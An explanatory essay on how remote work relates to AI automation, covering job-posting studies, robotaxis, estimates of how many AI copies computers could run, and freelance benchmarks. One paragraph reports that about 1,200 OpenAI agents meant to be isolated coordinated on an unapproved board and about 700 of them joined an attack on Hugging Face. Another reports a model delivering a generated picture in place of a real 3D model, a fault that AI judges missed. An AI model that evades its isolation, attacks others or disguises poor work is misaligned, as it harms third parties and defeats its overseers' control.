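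Schubert estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points, or by 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm. The same increase raised a firm's chance of mentioning generative AI by about 0.9 points. These effects are larger than they look, because only 3.6 percent of firms mentioned it.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Leaving out technology firms halved the estimate across firms. An April 2025 version of the study put the two effects at 0.6 and 2.2 points, so the estimate within firms has since fallen by about two thirds. Job advertisements also show what firms want from new staff, which may differ from how much existing staff use AI.

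Remote work probably helped because it made firms put their records and procedures online. Schubert also examined companies' calls with investors. Among the calls that showed a firm adopting generative AI, 44 percent mentioned existing data systems as a help and 29 percent mentioned cloud computing. When the building-materials wholesaler sent its bookkeeper home, it had to give her online access to the ledger and the invoices, and the AI that replaces her can use the same access.

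### Did AI then replace remote workers?

The 2025 version of *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) also estimated how generative AI affected remote hiring. It compared the 10% of firms whose jobs were most exposed to generative AI with a weighted mix of less exposed firms. Schubert chose the weights so that remote hiring in the two groups had followed the same path before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

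After the release, the remote share of advertisements at the most exposed firms fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 19 percent of its earlier level of 18.2 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes this as a fall in remote postings. But the exposed firms also advertised fewer jobs of every kind, so their number of remote postings probably fell by more than 19 percent.

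ChatGPT may not have caused all of this, because the gap opened in the quarter of its release, which gave firms only about a month to change their hiring. Schubert also notes that technology companies laid off many people in early 2023 for reasons that probably had little to do with ChatGPT. He left the estimate out of the main text of the 2026 revision.

The overlap between remote work and AI exposure makes their effects on hiring hard to separate. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Each kind of exposure, considered alone, predicted that the share of hires going to junior workers would fall by about five percentage points by 2025 for a large difference in exposure. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI often became indistinguishable from zero. They suggest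 that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and train. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, which fits this explanation.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found more evidence of an effect from AI. Using an exposure score that changes with each generation of the technology, it found that employment had fallen in the occupations whose exposure had risen most. The decline stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for changes in remote work. When they also adjusted for how much remote work each occupation had, at least half of the decline remained, though the estimate was less precise. So AI probably accounts for some of the recent losses in remote jobs, but a shrinking remote occupation isn't by itself evidence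 that software has taken over the work.

### Software at the controls

Schubert's 2025 version opens with a rule from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne: "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated." Even if that is right, the reverse doesn't follow, because software can do some work that nobody can do from home.

Driving is the clearest case of work that software can do but that can't be done from home. Dingel and Neiman didn't classify driving jobs as teleworkable, since drivers have to sit at the wheel. In a driverless taxi, an onboard computer steers and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors.

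Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes the figure from the state regulator's data. If a human driver completes 20 rides in a shift, those rides would have required about 2,550 shifts a day, or roughly 3,600 people working five days a week. Within a week in October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

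Taxis are unusually easy to automate in one respect, because passengers get in and out by themselves. A wholesaler's truck driver who delivers cement also unloads it and gets a signature. A driverless truck could bring the cement to a building site, but somebody there would have to unload it. Software that can only drive would therefore fully replace the worker in only some driving jobs.

Driverless taxis also need people to clean them, repair them and collect them when they break down. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, so mileage overstates how much useful work the software does. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer and return to charge.

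### Machines that people operate from a distance

Software can also operate a machine remotely. Suppose the wholesaler fits its forklift with cameras and a remote control, so that a driver can move pallets from an office across town. The driver's job is now teleworkable, although O*NET's averages won't reflect this until many firms do the same. The wholesaler has also made the forklift available to an AI, which can receive the same pictures and send the same commands.

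Network delay limits what a distant operator can do. A truck at 60 miles an hour travels nearly nine feet in a tenth of a second, so a command delayed that long may come too late to avoid a crash. A forklift moving slowly along an aisle can tolerate a longer delay. One solution for the truck is to have the distant operator choose where it goes while an onboard computer keeps it in its lane and stops for obstacles.

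Chemists who prepare samples by hand wear goggles and gloves for most of the day, so Dingel and Neiman's method codes their occupation as one that can't be done from home. In a networked laboratory, a chemist writes the experiment as a list of exact instructions, such as how much liquid to put in each of 96 small wells and how long to heat them. Automated instruments carry out the steps and send back the measurements. An AI confined to software could write these instructions, read the results and choose the next experiment.

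But the AI can run only the experiments that the laboratory's instruments allow. A technician still has to load the samples and refill the chemicals. If a cap sticks or a bubble blocks a tube, the AI may receive a strange measurement with no sign of the cause, whereas a chemist at the bench could see the bubble. Work that repeats the same few steps suits such a laboratory much better than work that needs new equipment every week.

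### Doesn't a car count as a body?

A critic could object that a taxi or a forklift is a body, so an AI that can use one is no longer software-only. The driverless rides would then be no evidence of what an AI could do with only a computer.

This objection is right about direct reach. The AI can book a taxi entirely through a computer, but it can't complete a drive across Los Angeles that way. The drive is part of its indirect reach, as are the errands it pays people to run. The bookkeeper can use her own body without anyone's permission, but an AI can command a machine only if somebody has built the machine, connected it and given the AI permission to use it.

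Even an AI that drove better than any person couldn't move the wholesaler's ten-year-old truck, which has no computer that could steer it. An estimate of how much driving an AI could do this year should therefore count the vehicles it could control. Counting driving jobs would show only how much it could do if owners replaced or converted every vehicle it can't control.

The answer also depends on who controls the software. Waymo's driving software runs in Waymo's cars, and an AI on another computer can't drive those cars just because it is also software. A sponsored AI can use whatever machines its sponsor owns or rents. An AI without a sponsor might be able to order a ride if the taxi company accepts its payment, but it can't control how the car drives, and the company can close its account at any time.

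### Work done in person by habit, preference or rule

Some people work in person even though their work doesn't involve handling objects. A financial adviser sits across a desk from a customer, asks about his savings and explains a pension. An AI could have the same conversation by phone.

Dingel and Neiman's estimate of jobs that can be done from home excluded nearly 9 percent of US jobs only because they involve contact with the public, which gives a rough idea of how much such work there is. An AI could probably take over only part of this work, because some of these jobs involve physical tasks that the survey missed and some customers would insist on a person.

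The reason for meeting in person affects how easily an AI could take over.

- **Habit.** A builder may phone in his order every Monday because he has always done so. He might switch to an AI on the first day the wholesaler offers one.
- **Preference.** A widow who is sorting out her husband's estate may want a person to talk to. Price can still matter to her. If an hour with an adviser costs $150 and an hour with an AI costs $1, she might ask the AI most of her questions and save the adviser for the decision that worries her.
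- **Rule.** If the law requires a licensed person to give the advice, neither a low price nor a willing customer is enough.

Waymo's record month shows that many people will accept software in place of a human driver. But taxi passengers mainly want to arrive, and may even enjoy the silence, so their choice is weaker evidence about patients who want reassurance. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found the largest decline in office support, particularly in customer service jobs, which is consistent with firms giving customers' questions to software. That is weak evidence of what customers prefer, though, because callers usually can't choose whether a person or software answers. Better evidence would come from people who could choose freely between an AI and a person who gave equally good advice.

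Classifying whole occupations hides some of the work that software could do. Few healthcare practitioners' jobs count as teleworkable, but a doctor might spend ten minutes of an appointment asking about a cough, which an AI could do, and two listening to the patient's chest, which would still require someone to hold the stethoscope.

In teaching, the proxy instead overstates how much of the work software can do. Nearly all teachers' jobs count as teleworkable. An AI can explain fractions to a seven-year-old on a screen, but it can't keep him in the room. During the lockdown, a parent often did that.

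Nick Bloom, an economist who studies remote work, advised people in 2023 to protect themselves from AI by taking a job with "some in-person interaction, even if that's every other month". Schubert quotes this beside Frey and Osborne's rule. The advice is sound if the meeting accomplishes something a call would not, but it offers much less protection if the people in the meeting would accept a call as soon as it became cheaper.

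### When a firm redesigns the job

Firms can also change a job so that nobody needs to be present. Toll collectors used to sit in booths, take coins and raise barriers, which few people would have called a job for software. Road operators replaced them with cameras that read number plates and software that bills each driver. The new system doesn't use coins, so operators didn't need a robot to handle them, which would have been hard to build.

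O*NET would describe the toll collector's job as handling money and dealing with the public, and that description would stay accurate until the booth closed. A survey of how people work now can't show how easily a firm could reorganize that work.

However, redesign takes money and time. Suppose the wholesaler pays someone $45,000 a year to check trucks at the gate, and a barrier with cameras would cost $90,000 plus $5,000 a year to maintain. The barrier would pay for itself in a little over two years. At a small branch where someone checks the gate for only an hour a day, that would take many years. The wholesaler therefore has good reason to automate only the first job, even though software may be able to do both equally well.

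### Work that nobody does now

Every estimate of teleworkable jobs or tasks starts from work that people already do, so it leaves out work that nobody does because it would take too much of someone's time. A firm may sign hundreds of contracts and read only the largest, or check one payment in fifty for errors.

Suppose the wholesaler receives 2,700 small invoices a month and pays them without checking. About 2 percent contain an overcharge, which averages $40, so a check that catches every error would recover an average of 80 cents per invoice. The bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and needs five minutes to check each invoice. The table compares her with an AI that is equally accurate and costs 5 cents per invoice. All the numbers are illustrative.

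| | The bookkeeper | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking one invoice | $2.50 | $0.05 |
| Average amount recovered | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Gain or loss per invoice | −$1.70 | +$0.75 |
| Gain or loss on 2,700 invoices | −$4,590 | +$2,025 |

The firm was right to leave the invoices unchecked while it had only the bookkeeper, because checking them all would have taken 225 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. But it would be right to have the AI check them all. A survey of jobs could not have counted those 225 hours, because nobody had ever worked them.

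Counting the hours would also exaggerate what the work is worth. At the bookkeeper's wage, 225 hours cost $6,750, but the checks recover only $2,160. Work that firms skip because of its cost is usually worth less than a person's wages, since otherwise they would already pay someone to do it. The exceptions are tasks that no person could do in time at any wage, such as examining every card payment in the second before a bank approves it, which banks have used software to do for years.

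Checking invoices cheaply with an AI can also create work for people. Suppose the AI needs a count of the goods to tell whether an invoice is wrong, so it asks the foreman to count 135 deliveries a month. If each count takes him ten minutes and his time also costs $30 an hour, the counts cost $675 and reduce the monthly gain to $1,350. If he is already busy, he won't do some of the counts.

The wholesaler's AI can check these invoices only because the firm lets it see them. An AI acting for nobody has no such access to private contracts and payments, but it can read public records about as well as a sponsored one can. It could go through every planning application in a county or every set of published company accounts, which few people would have the patience to do. Acting on the results would be harder, since a council or company might not answer a letter from a sender it couldn't identify.

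## How fast, how numerous and how good are AI workers?

The wholesaler's AI can reach the 2,700 small invoices that nobody used to check. How many it checks correctly depends on how long each one takes, how many hours a week the AI runs, how many copies the firm runs, and how often its answers are right.

People often multiply the first three of these together. A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, and a week has 168 hours, so an AI that never stops works 4.2 times as long. If it is also ten times as fast, one copy does the work of 42 people, and 1,000 copies do the work of 42,000:

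1,000 copies × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000 workers

This figure is only theoretical because it assumes that every copy always has something to do, that the copies never get in each other's way, that nothing they depend on slows them down, and that their work is as good as a person's. It also treats speed and copies as interchangeable, which they often aren't. A customer waiting on the phone benefits from a fast AI but not from the other 999 copies. An accounting firm with 1,000 ledgers benefits from the copies even if each works no faster than a bookkeeper.

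### How fast one copy works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or eight a second. In spot checks for Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), leading models wrote 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user. By this measure, they write roughly four to seven times as fast as a person thinks.

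But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same task. On software tasks that take people an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Writing all of them one after another at 35 tokens a second would take between 48 minutes and nearly eight hours. The true time may be much shorter, because some of those tokens may be text the model reads, and it can read many at once.

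On other tasks the AI is clearly much faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. Two systems can also reach the same quality at very different speeds. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* ranks systems on 122 professional tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4 percent of them, but Kimi ran for 61 hours and Opus for 177.

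The "ten times" in the example is therefore reasonable for some tasks and too high for others. It is also the low end of Amodei's estimate, since he expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Hours are easier to measure than speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how long the company's researchers run their AI agents, counted in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August 2026, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. These figures don't show how much the agents accomplished, because eight hours of failed work count as much as eight hours of successful work.

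### How many copies existing computers could run

In 2022, Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that whoever trained the first human-level AI could immediately use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. His estimate was for an AI built around 2036.

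Amodei uses the same idea with nearer dates. He expects the computers used to train powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, which he says fits the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.

Epoch AI instead started from hardware that already existed. Using reports about OpenAI's chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, it estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then needed to know how many tokens equal a person's working day, and it tried two answers:

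- If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, a day's work is 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers.
- If GPT-5 needs as many tokens as it used on the software tasks, a day's work is between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of scale. It also covers only tasks that the AI can already do.

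Epoch AI compared this with a method closer to Karnofsky's, which divides the available computing power by the amount a human brain may use. The second method gave only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's lower figure for the computing power needed to run one copy, the same chips would support about 1.2 million. His estimate of several hundred million workers depends on a training run so large that the chips OpenAI had for running models in 2025 would have needed about 270 years to complete it.

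01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimated that the world could support 6.8 million AI workers. One of its methods was to calculate how many workers could be paid for with the roughly $90 billion a year that AI providers were earning. It assumed that each worker would produce 100 tokens a second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month.

| Estimate | Computers it covers | What it counts | Result |
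|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that train a human-level AI around 2036 | Copies running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Amodei | Those that train powerful AI, perhaps around 2027 | Instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's, in 2025 | Human workdays completed per day | 7 million |
| 01.me | Those of the major AI providers, early 2026 | AI workers on a 40-hour week | 6.8 million |

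The last two results are close only by coincidence, since one covers a single company and the other the whole world. The 01.me method also measures what customers were paying for, which may be less than the hardware could do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models, so the world's hardware could run many more workers than OpenAI's.

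The estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI's 7 million is already a number of human workdays, so multiplying it by ten for speed or by 4.2 for hours would count those advantages twice. Amodei's figure is a number of running instances, so it can be multiplied by both. One million instances working around the clock would equal 42 million human workers at ten times human speed, or 420 million at 100 times. Elsewhere in the essay, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, which is near the bottom of that range.

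Epoch AI made a more recent estimate, in tokens rather than workers. It considered all the chips of two of Nvidia's newest types, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimated that these chips could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6, a free-to-download model about as capable as GPT-5. If each AI worker needs 100 tokens a second, as 01.me assumed, between 5 million and 200 million could run at once.

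The range is wide because a model works more slowly when a request contains more text. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens, and the high figure is for requests with 8,000. An AI checking one invoice against one delivery note would be near the high end, while one consulting a year of correspondence with the supplier would be near the low end.

This capacity is growing about 3.4 times a year, but demand seems to be growing faster, at around ten times a year by the rough measures Epoch AI found. A firm that wants 1,000 copies will have to compete with others for the chips to run them.

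A given set of chips can't run the most copies of a model at the highest speed. To generate each token, the chips first have to load the model from memory. One load can serve many users, so adding users adds little delay at first. In a simplified calculation for short requests, Epoch AI found that a rack of 72 chips reaches its maximum total output at about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, each extra user slows down the others.

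### Copies share their mistakes

Suppose three bookkeepers check the same invoice and each has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If three copies of an AI have the same error rate but always make the same mistakes, the vote will be wrong 10 percent of the time, so the second and third copies add nothing. Real copies are somewhere in between, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

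Copies of the same AI can also make the same mistake at the same time. A supplier might change the layout of its invoices so that an AI reads the tax as the total. If 1,000 of the supplier's customers use that AI, all of them could pay the wrong amount in the same week. A thousand human bookkeepers would make other mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make that one at once. But the AI's developer could correct the fault once for all 1,000 firms, which would be much faster than retraining 1,000 bookkeepers.

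The Center for AI Safety found a related problem when it built an AI judge to mark the work of other AI systems. The judge opened each piece of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human judges. When they tested it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 percent.

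One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. AI systems are still poor at operating 3D modelling software, so AI judges tend to miss faults that AI workers often make.

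AI checking still has some use. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The Center for AI Safety also had a second agent criticize each piece of work in progress, which improved the results. But a firm that relied on copies to approve each other's work would probably think the work was better than it was.

### Dividing the work among copies

A thousand copies of an AI can check 1,000 separate ledgers without communicating. Closing the books of one large company is harder to divide, because some steps need the results of others. If a job takes one copy 100 hours, and ten of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence, extra copies cannot finish it in less than ten hours.

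The copies may also need to tell each other what they are doing. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, so they can't all keep in touch. Human organizations handle the same problem with managers and departments, and copies of an AI could be organized the same way.

In 2026, one engineer used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system. The engineer ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A port is unusually well suited to being divided among many AI workers, because the old program shows exactly what each part of the new one has to do, and its results can be used to check the new program's. A firm that wants a new accounting system has no such model to copy and must first decide what the system should do.

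An incident at OpenAI shows that agents can also coordinate with little human help. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board during a test in July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined in a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work on the same thing at once, but poor evidence of how productive they would be in ordinary work, because a count of messages doesn't measure how many were useful.

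### What the computing costs

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a software task that would take an engineer an hour for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At those prices, the 42,000 AI workers in the example would cost $1.7 million to $17 million a week, and engineers would cost $84 million to $168 million for the same hours.

So the AI is cheap compared with the people it would replace, but running a thousand copies at that rate is still expensive. A sponsor would pay for them only if it had enough valuable work to keep them busy. $1.7 million a week is a lot for an AI with no sponsor to earn or steal. At the higher price, one week's bill would exceed all the payments Visa counted on the cryptocurrency system x402.

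By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its most thorough setting, costs $7.09 per task on Artificial Analysis's coding tests.

### How often freelance clients would accept the work

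The best evidence on the quality of AI's remote work comes from a test built from real freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects. They began with 550 projects and kept 240, including some from outside Upwork. Each project came with the client's instructions, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional delivered.

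The projects include product animations, building plans, music arrangements, logos and data charts. They took professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork, projects that required talking to the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

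An AI agent receives the instructions and files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work he had ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but almost everything failed in the first round, and judges who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

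In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the set's total value. Across the agents tested, about 46 percent of the work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files. Some work had more than one of these faults. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at editing sound, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

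The best score rose to 4.17 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, consistent with the failure rate of more than 95 percent that MIT FutureTech cited that April. It then rose much faster, reaching 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, with Claude Fable 5 in July. GPT-5.5 reached 6.25 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.33 percent that same month. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5's first published score of 16.1 percent.

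Fable 5 still led the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July. Anthropic, which developed Fable 5, and OpenAI have both released newer models since then, so the 15.8 percent figure may understate what AI could do by October.

Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. At first, agents had at most $30 of computing per project. They had one hour to finish, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and the critic that reviewed their work. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend $50 per project, and Fable 5 could spend $150 because its tokens cost more.

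Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise, though. The testers had already extended the time limit and added software for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4 percent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also scored differently with the same budget. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is harder to interpret because Fable 5's budget was three times as large.

The budgets also put a ceiling on what each accepted project cost. If a model spent its whole budget every time, the cost of its failures would have to be added to the cost of its successes:

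| Model | Automation rate | Budget per project | Highest possible cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 percent | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 percent | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 percent | $150 | $949 |

Two of these figures exceed the $633 that professionals charged on average. The real costs were lower, because the testers chose budgets that most projects would not use up. But the table shows why a low price per attempt doesn't guarantee a low price per finished project.

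### Longer projects were not harder

On many tests of software skills, AI systems succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professionals had taken, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time increased.

Whether the models can do a task seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. They can't reliably transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, and they fail at testing fast-moving computer games for faults. Yet they can finish some illustrations that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't assume that AI will take over her staff's short tasks before their long ones.

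### Finding the acceptable work

Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent also reduces the useful output of the 1,000 copies. If they worked around the clock on projects of median length, at ten times human speed, they would finish about 146,000 projects a week. Clients would accept about 23,000 of those, the same number that 6,600 professionals could complete in a week.

But people would have to check all 146,000 projects to find the 23,000 acceptable ones. The judges in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average to compare one piece of AI work with the professional's. At that pace, checking 146,000 projects a week would take nearly 700 people working full time. The checking would still be worthwhile, since each person would find about 33 acceptable projects a week, while a professional could complete only three or four in that time.

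In practice the checking would take longer, because a real client wouldn't have the finished professional version that the judges used for comparison. Clients would also need people to complete the other 123,000 projects, unless the AI could improve them on a second attempt.

### Higher scores on GDPval

AI does far better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. Judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83 percent of cases. Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor.

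| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Type of work | Mostly visual and audio projects | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Information given to the AI | Only what it needs | Much more than it needs | Only what it needs |
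| Best score in February 2026 | 4 percent | 30 percent | 74 percent |

In a typical GDPval task, the AI prepares a price quotation for a customer who wants medical equipment. It receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and can look up the relevant standards online. This work is text and arithmetic, which suit language models, whereas many Remote Labor Index projects require judging how something looks. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 74 and 4 percent.

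The scores also differ because the tests set different standards. On GDPval, experts choose between the AI's answer and a professional's, and the 74 percent includes 14 points for ties. On APEX-Agents, another AI marks each answer against a list of facts it should contain, and the tasks were deliberately made hard for models. Of the three tests, APEX-Agents has the tasks that take people the least time, yet the AI did much worse on them than on GDPval, perhaps partly because it had to search through folders full of files from unrelated projects.

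Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best system tested, passed 45.9 percent of Snorkel AI's 122 professional tasks. The benchmark's scores aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, but they suggest that even the newest models fail many professional tasks when the test is demanding enough.

### From single tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on these tests would not show that AI can take over whole jobs, because the tasks are self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, written it down, and collected the information. The AI works alone and hands in one answer. It can't ask the client what he meant, and nobody asks for changes afterwards.

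A test might give the AI 200 payments and 200 invoices to match. The bookkeeper's work rarely comes in that form. At the wholesaler, one payment is $300 short. The bookkeeper remembers that this customer complained about broken tiles, asks the sales manager if he promised a discount, and decides not to send a reminder. Matching the other 199 payments may have taken most of her morning, but much of her value to the firm lies in how she handled the short payment.

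Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change such jobs without eliminating them. Programmers who use AI already spend less time writing code and more time planning, giving instructions and checking results. The bookkeeper might likewise let the AI match the payments and spend her time on the exceptions.

The tests could also understate what AI can do in a real job. An employee who can ask questions may succeed where someone with only a written brief would fail, and an AI at the wholesaler could likewise ask the sales manager about the discount. Freelance projects resemble these tests more closely than office jobs do, because a freelancer often works from a short brief and knows little else about the client.

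OpenAI's figures from its own research staff come closer to real working conditions. The company reports that, under human direction, its AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI is measuring its own products and used an AI to decide which tasks succeeded, so the true success rate may be lower.

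How many copies a firm can use therefore depends partly on how often they need help. Suppose the wholesaler's owner takes ten minutes to settle a copy's question or correct its mistake. He can do this 48 times in an eight-hour day. If every copy needs him once a day, he can keep only 48 of the 1,000 working, however cheap the rest are.

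## Can speed and numbers make up for work the AI cannot reach?

If an owner can answer 48 questions a day and each copy of an AI needs one answer a day, a 49th copy adds nothing. Any other step that the AI can't do itself can limit its output in the same way. How much a faster AI or more copies can add depends on how long those steps take and whether the work can be done without them.

### One project

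Closing the wholesaler's accounts at the end of the year takes 100 hours. The staff spend 90 of those hours at a computer and ten counting stock. If an AI does the computer work 100 times as fast, the 90 hours become 54 minutes, but the counting still takes ten hours. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times as fast.

The same calculation works for any project. If a share p of the time is digital, and an AI does that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

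1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In this formula, 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p ÷ s is what remains of the digital time.

| Digital share of the project | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Even an AI that works instantly can make a project that is 90 percent digital at most ten times as fast, because the other 10 percent still takes as long as before. Once the AI is 100 times as fast as the bookkeeper, making it ten times faster again would save the wholesaler only 49 minutes, while connected scales that cut the stock count from ten hours to one would save nine hours.

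A sponsor can also save more time than extra speed does. Suppose an insurance claim takes a person ten hours of desk work, plus a visit to a building site to count broken tiles. In the earlier example, such a visit took the firm's driver one hour and a hired stranger four. An AI that works 100 times as fast as a person does the desk work in six minutes. It finishes the claim in 66 minutes with the driver, but without a sponsor it has to wait for the stranger and needs just over four hours. Doubling the AI's speed would save three minutes in either case.

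A thousand copies of the AI could close the accounts of 1,000 firms on the same day, as long as each firm has somebody to count the stock. If one person had to count for all of them, it would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

The people who used to do the desk work could help with the counting. If the wholesaler's staff spent all their 100 hours on it, they could count the stock in ten warehouses in the time they used to take to close one set of accounts. How much an economy gains from AI therefore depends partly on how many people move from digital work to work that AI can't do.

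### The whole economy

The project formula assumes that nobody can skip the stock count. An economy has more room to adjust, because customers can buy different things and firms can change how they work. Epoch AI's essay on remote work allows for this with a production function, an equation that relates the work people and machines put in to the output they get:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is total output.
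- A is the general level of productivity.
- R is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI do it.
- N is the amount of all other work.
- α is the weight of remote work in production. Barnett sets it at 0.34, the share of tasks that GPT-4o labeled remote.
- ρ sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

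We can see the effect of the elasticity by setting Y, A, R and N to 1, then multiplying R by 1,000. Keeping N at 1 assumes that nobody who loses a remote job takes another kind of job.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66), or about 1.5 times its original level. With an elasticity of 1, the equation simplifies to Y = A × R^α × N^(1 − α), and output is 1,000^0.34, or about 10.5, times its original level. With an elasticity of 10, ρ is 0.9, and output is about 300 times its original level.

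Corn chips show why a low elasticity gives such a small gain. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the price covers processing, packaging, trucks and shops, so the bag would still cost about $3.90 if farmers gave their corn away.

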